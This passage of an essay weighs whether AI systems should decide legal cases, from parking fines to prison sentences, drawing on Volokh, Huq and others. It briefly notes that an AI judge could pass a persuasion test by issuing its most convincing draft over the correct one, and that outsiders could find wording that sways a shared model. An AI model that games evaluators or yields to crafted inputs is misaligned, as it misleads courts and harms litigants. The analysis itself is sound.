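One reply is that only some people would have to accept the cheaper service. Levesque (2024) calls elites' ability to get human treatment while everyone else gets automation "analog privilege". In legal services, most people get "economy-class approximations" and the well-off pay for human lawyers. Courts could develop similarly, with software for the cleaner and human arbitrators for companies. This is a good reason to give everyone the same access to a human judge, but not to make the cleaner wait for her €900 until the state has hired enough judges.

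Huq (2020) points out in *A Right to a Human Decision* that lower costs also affect how often the state uses its powers. If a city can issue a fine for almost nothing, it may fine people for lapses that a traffic warden would have ignored. The argument from cost is therefore stronger for decisions that people ask for, such as whether to grant benefits, than for penalties.

### Treating like cases alike

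Two people who committed the same offence can get different sentences because they came before different judges. Volokh (2019) adds in *Chief Justice Robots* that judges may favour people who are tall, good-looking or charismatic, or lawyers who contributed to their election campaigns. A court could run the same case through software again under a different name to see whether the result changes, but it can't run this test on a judge, who would remember the case.

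In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that bad human decisions do not show that machines would decide better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Consistency is also worth little if the software ignores a difference that should matter, such as whether a tenant owes three months' rent because he gambled or because he was in hospital.

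Equal treatment can also mean several things that conflict. Suppose a program predicts which defendants would reoffend if released. In group A, 500 of 1,000 people would reoffend, and in group B, 200 of 1,000 would. The program flags 500 people in A, of whom 400 would reoffend, and 200 people in B, of whom 160 would. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct, and the program flags 80% of the people who would reoffend. But it wrongly flags 20% of the people in A who would not reoffend (100 of 500), compared with 5% in B (40 of 800).

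These rates can all be equal only if the two groups reoffend equally often or the predictions are perfect. Huq treats this as a problem of equality that judges don't solve, since their errors can be just as unevenly distributed and may be more frequent.

### Volokh's persuasion test

Volokh would assess an AI judge by the opinions it writes, not by how it works. In his test, named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill, an AI system and perhaps ten average human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. The system passes if its opinions persuade the panel at least as often as the average human's do.

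Volokh judges opinions by whether they persuade rather than whether they are correct, because experts often disagree about the correct answer. A reader who is persuaded by an opinion, and not just impressed by it, thinks its result is right. Volokh doesn't see how she could then call its author bad at judging.

A system could meet this standard by writing the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result and issuing the one most likely to persuade. Findings of fact need a different test because a false story can be persuasive. For these, Volokh would use recorded testimony from cases in which the organisers know the truth, perhaps because conclusive evidence turned up later.

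The system would start by drafting opinions for judges. If they almost never had to revise its drafts, and it passed the test, the court could promote it to judge, much as a law firm makes an associate a partner and stops checking her work. Businesses could try it in arbitration first. Volokh thinks that American courts would generally need a constitutional amendment to make an AI a judge, since the Constitution was written for human judges who take oaths and receive salaries.

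The panel can easily miss what an opinion leaves out. Jeanniot's award in Quebec may have looked persuasive until somebody looked up the cases. Volokh trusts retired judges to resist manipulation, but their experience doesn't reveal a fact the author omitted. The organisers could reduce this problem by giving the panel the full record and the losing side's objections.

A more basic difficulty is that the wrong result may have a more persuasive argument than the right one. Suttle and Lillis think that a judge who always agrees with the most convincing advocate is a bad judge, and Volokh's system would similarly choose the most convincing of its own drafts. Ten cases are also far too few to test a system, because one that goes badly wrong in one case out of 50 has about an 82% chance of getting through ten without a bad error. Volokh's numbers are only illustrations, though, and a court could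 test software on thousands of cases.

### Someone who takes responsibility

Passing this test would not be enough if a decision by software can wrong someone even when it is correct. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that it can when fundamental interests are at stake, especially life and liberty, because respect for a person's dignity then requires a moral agent who takes responsibility for the decision. Susienka bases this partly on the vulnerability that people share, and thinks that communities that hand such decisions to AI give up some of their responsibility for one another. Susienka also holds that judges, doctors and citizens degrade their own dignity when they hand over these decisions.

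This demand goes further than wanting someone who can be sued or dismissed. An attribution rule could make a minister answerable for a ten-year sentence, but she would not have faced the defendant or concluded that he should lose ten years of his life.

The defendant may reply that he cares more about the result. If software convicted fewer innocent people than juries do, a man wrongly convicted by a jury could complain that the state had chosen the worse method, even though twelve people had taken responsibility for the mistake. Susienka's argument is most convincing when humans and software are about equally accurate. It doesn't apply to automatic parking fines, which don't threaten anyone's life or liberty.

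### Judges who can be judged

A judge arrested for drunk driving would face the same kind of trial as the drivers she has sentenced. The law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson call this role-reversibility. They think democratic government requires judges to be vulnerable to the process and effects of their own decisions, and software is not. They see this as a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become better by every practical measure. *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy, even in principle.

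In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility serves further ends, which a system of AI judges might achieve in another way. For example, if the aim is to stop people from imposing burdens they would not accept themselves, it may be enough that the legislators who approve the software must also obey its rulings. This works only if legislators can't buy their way out of those rulings, as Levesque's analog privilege would let them do.

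Role-reversal is also rather theoretical for many human judges. A federal judge with a job for life will probably never need unemployment benefits. But she can at least imagine needing them, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that this affects how she listens.

Their point about mercy is harder to answer. GPT-4o dismissed the sympathetic facts in the war-crimes appeal even when Posner and Saran told it to consider them. A model trained differently might weigh such facts, though Brennan-Marquez and Henderson would deny that the result was mercy. A state could instead let a person show mercy by reducing the sentences that software imposes, as presidents and governors do with pardons. But that person could show mercy only in cases they knew about, and most prisoners never come to a governor's attention.

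### Code that interprets and enforces

Parliament enacts a statute, a court interprets it, and a bailiff enforces the court's ruling. The legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt argues that software can combine these steps into one. In *Code-Driven Law* (2020), she uses the title term for legal rules that a legislature, an agency or a party to a contract has written as computer code.

Suppose a statute stops a benefit when the recipient "stays abroad without good reason". A programmer has to turn these words into definite conditions, such as 28 days abroad with no medical certificate on file. The software then applies her interpretation of the statute to every future case and stops payments accordingly. A woman who stayed abroad to bury her father can't argue that she had a good reason, because the program has no place to enter one.

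Hildebrandt thinks that the vagueness of legal language is useful because it lets people contest what a rule means and judges adapt it to events nobody foresaw. Someone has to remove that vagueness before a rule can be written as code. Adding more exceptions doesn't solve this, since programmers can't list everything that might happen. She accepts that people can still challenge a program's output in court, as long as the program operates under the rule of law, and she suggests that many would.

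Her argument about vagueness is weaker against language models, which could take the woman's letter into account. But if a model stops the woman's payments as soon as it decides, she has to contest its interpretation without the money. A waiting period before enforcement would help her more than a better model, because it restores some of the separation between interpreting a rule and enforcing it.

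### One model in every court

Appeals work partly because the second court doesn't make all the same mistakes as the first. Suppose trial courts decide 10% of cases wrongly, every loser appeals, and the appeal court misses 10% of those errors. Then 1% of all cases stay wrong. If both courts rely on the same AI model and it repeats its mistakes, nearly all of the original 10% may stay wrong.

A second model may fail to catch the first one's mistakes even if it comes from another company. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used language models to grade legal reasoning about European human rights cases. The models agreed with one another far more than with trained human annotators, and they graded too generously on the hardest step, deciding whether a restriction on a right is proportionate. Grading an argument differs from deciding a case, but models that are lenient in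 the same way could also approve one another's mistakes.

A shared model would also give its controller a power that nobody has over human judges. A government that dislikes how judges treat asylum seekers has to replace the judges or change the law, but with a shared model it could alter thousands of rulings through a software update. An outsider could also influence rulings by finding wording that makes the model decide in their favour. Volokh, who otherwise supports AI judges, considers hacking and exploitable glitches more serious obstacles than the theoretical objections.

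Human courts repeat errors too, since a mistaken precedent from the highest court binds every court below it. An agency can also reverse a shared error in bulk once someone finds it. But a precedent is public, so lawyers can read and attack its reasoning, while a model may have a tendency that nobody has noticed. A legislature could narrow this difference by requiring courts to publish test results for each version of the model and to keep the version fixed during a case. Keeping appeals with human judges would help more, if they don't start from the model's answer.

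Huq shares the concern about concentrated power but doubts that giving each person a right to a human decision would help. He thinks it takes "heroic assumptions" to expect scattered individuals to correct an imbalance of power by exercising such a right. He is disappointed with consent rules for online privacy for a similar reason. He would rather break up concentrations of power directly.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

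The law already contains parts of a right to a human decision, such as Article 22 of the GDPR. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a risk score can't be the determining factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Huq rejects all four of the possible justifications he considers for a general right.

He first considers accuracy, and finds that software often makes fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. Flint, Michigan, had a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes, but after public pressure the city went back to having people choose, and they found far fewer. On the other hand, a woman in Arkansas lost her chance of housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and she got the error corrected only because one conscientious person looked into it. She needed a way to get the error corrected, which doesn't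 require a human to make every decision.

The second justification is that people want to take part in decisions about themselves and to give their reasons. Huq observes that the American right to a lawyer mostly protects a defendant's choice of someone to speak for her, not her personal involvement. He also distrusts general appeals to dignity, a word that US Supreme Court justices have used in five senses. He suggests that software might even spare welfare applicants some humiliation if they find a program easier to face than a clerk.

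Third, people may object to being judged on statistics about others. Huq borrows an example about a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone who knows only this can be fairly sure the screen was blue when a friend walked past. The friend, who saw it, has better evidence in one respect, because she would have believed something else if the screen had been red. Suppose a city fined a driver because drivers like him usually speed. He would be fined however he drove, so the fine would give him no reason to slow down.

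Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest, not the driver's. That seems too quick, because the driver can reasonably complain that he would have been fined whatever he did. But this objection is to the evidence, and it no longer applies if the software uses a speed camera.

The last justification concerns effects on society as a whole, including the concentration of power. Human deciders may also help the law adapt to new situations. Huq thinks other institutions could keep the law open to revision, so this benefit doesn't establish an individual right to a human decision.

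He does accept that software shouldn't decide where the data are inadequate, where nobody can define what it should predict, or where the decision has an ethical component. For other decisions, he proposes a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, made by a system that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets the usual standards of performance.

The third limit excluded most trials in 2020, when Huq was writing about software that predicts outcomes from data. Language models now write plausible answers to ethical questions, so it is harder to exclude them by arguing that the technology can't do the task. Anyone who still wants to exclude them needs the kind of moral argument that Huq hoped to avoid.

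### Newer replies

Paar (2026) argues that AI differs from judges in kind because it lacks the social skills to establish facts, the legal skills to assess them, and the ability to justify its conclusions. The claim about legal skills is hard to reconcile with GPT-5's perfect score on the car accident cases. But those cases had no witnesses, so Paar may still be right about establishing facts.

Susienka, by contrast, argues from dignity rather than from AI's lack of skill, so better models can't refute her argument. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, also starts from dignity and uses it to interpret the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026) argues that Article 6 and its equivalent in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already require a human judge, and that this requirement should be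 made explicit in both.

A South African judge has taken a similar view of his country's constitution. The High Court's *FJL v TGO* (2026) concerned an order that kept two children at their private school. The lower court's judgment had cited a non-existent case five times. Justice Opperman could not establish that AI had produced the reasoning, but he wrote that if he had found that "the true decision maker was a machine", he would have held that this breached the right to be heard by a court. Webber Wentzel's *The right to a human judge* says the remark isn't binding, but finds support for it in the constitution, which provides for a "woman or man" to hold judicial office. As with Volokh's amendment, the wording settles what the country's courts may do now, but not whether the wording should change.

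*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) is closer to Huq's view and concludes that this right has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity. It proposes involving people before, after and above the automated process instead of relying on a person within it. For example, they could help choose the criteria, hear complaints, and have the power to shut the system down.

Shany (2023) considers the right to a human decision in light of past justifications for new human rights. These include moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. The right might be justified on these grounds even if Huq is correct that no single principle requires it. But its political support may not last. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that the public may in time demand decisions made by AI.

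### Five possible rules

A ban on automated declarations would satisfy Susienka and protect people from errors that a shared model repeats. If it covered everything, it would also stop a program from renewing a boat registration. A ban limited to courts is more plausible, but it is difficult to enforce because a judge can sign whatever a chatbot writes, and deliberations are secret.

Mandatory human sign-off keeps a person's name on every decision. Under Nevada's plan, the referee could sign a ruling in five minutes instead of three hours, but she could hardly read a hearing transcript in that time. If she disagreed with the software's ruling, she would have to revise it, and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. The investigation could help the agency find faults, but the extra work and scrutiny would also give her a reason to agree.

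The researcher Madeleine Elish calls people who oversee automated systems a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame when a system fails. AIhub adds that they also prevent failures by constantly correcting the software, which gets the credit for being reliable. According to *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026), courts may make judges responsible for overseeing the same systems they use. A judge who relies on a system to get through her cases may scrutinize it less carefully.

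Consent works best between parties of similar strength. Volokh suggests that a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases for an AI arbitrator and approve it if they accepted its results. Meliniotis (2026), in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, doubts that consent is enough to make a fully autonomous system's output binding in English construction disputes, because adjudication is a human practice of responsible judgment. But courts already enforce an expert's valuation as a contract term when the parties have agreed to be bound by it. Parties could presumably agree to be bound by software in the same way, even if a court refused to call the result an award.

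If only decisions with fixed criteria are automated, legislators can accept the results in advance, as the Registrar of boats can, but the system can't take an unusual excuse into account. Fixed criteria can also be unlawful, as the formula in Australia's Robodebt scheme was.

If AI systems issue decisions and people can require a human to reconsider them, most people get a quick answer and human reviewers can concentrate on disputes. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, propose an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, in addition to general regulation of AI systems. Such a right doesn't help people who never complain, unless someone also audits the decisions they accepted.

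A legislature could let software approve benefits but require a person to consider each refusal. Eligible applicants would get their money sooner, and nobody would lose a benefit without a human decision. The agency would still have to look for wrongful approvals, because fraudsters would soon learn what the software accepts.

### Six criteria and five cases

The appropriate rule for a decision depends on how much harm a mistake can do, how much judgement the decision requires, and whether anyone can undo it. It also depends on whether the people affected freely agreed to the procedure, whether they can effectively contest the result, and whether a named person must answer for it.

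| | Parking fine | Tax assessment | Small claim | Prison sentence | Household purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Usually low | From trivial to ruinous | Moderate, but high for a poor party | Very high | Low if there is a spending limit |
| Discretion | Little, except about excuses | Little for wages, more for disputed expenses | Often considerable, especially about whom to believe | Considerable, within limits set by law | Whatever the buyer leaves open |
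| Reversibility | A refund undoes most of the harm | A refund helps, but not if the taxpayer has lost a business | The winner may have spent the money | Release doesn't give back the years served | Depends on the shop and the payment method |
| Consent | None | None | Possible if both parties agree | Doubtful, because the defendant is under pressure | Given when the buyer sets up the agent |
| Ability to contest | Good if there is a photograph | Good with records and an accountant | Fairly good, since both parties know the facts | Good with a lawyer and an appeal | A complaint to the shop or card issuer |
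| Named answerable person | Head of the parking authority | Head of the tax office | The judge, or an official named by law | The sentencing judge | The buyer, or the developer if the agent ignored a limit |

Parking fines and tax assessments based on wages and fixed rates suit automation if a person can reconsider them. Disputed business expenses need an official to examine the evidence. Software could decide small claims if both parties agree and can appeal to a judge. Household purchases by an AI agent need little more than a spending limit that the agent can't change.

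Adding up the criteria would be a mistake, because a decision can meet several of them and still be a bad one to automate. Prison sentencing has a named judge, and the defendant usually has a lawyer and can appeal. It is still the worst case for automation, and a ban makes most sense there. The years in prison are lost even if the appeal succeeds, and choosing a sentence requires judgement that nobody can check against a fixed answer.

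The criteria also conflict with one another. Low stakes make a parking fine suitable for automation, but they make it hardly worth contesting. A driver who would lose half a day's pay to challenge a $60 fine will probably pay it even if the photograph shows someone else's car. The authority should therefore check a random sample of fines itself.

Less discretion makes errors easier to prove but leaves less room for excuses. If the rule is that nobody may park for more than an hour, a driver can clear herself by showing that she left after 50 minutes, but not by explaining that she stayed longer because a passenger had collapsed.

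Making rulings reversible can hurt the person who was right. If the cleaner wins her €900 and her employer can reopen the case for a year, she can't safely spend the money on rent. A short deadline for reopening cases helps her if she wins, but it also gives her less time to challenge a wrong ruling against her.

Arguments from consent and arguments from high stakes conflict most sharply when courts are slow. Suppose a court offers a man in jail awaiting trial a ruling by software tomorrow or by a judge in six months. He may well choose the software, though he would prefer the judge if both could rule tomorrow.
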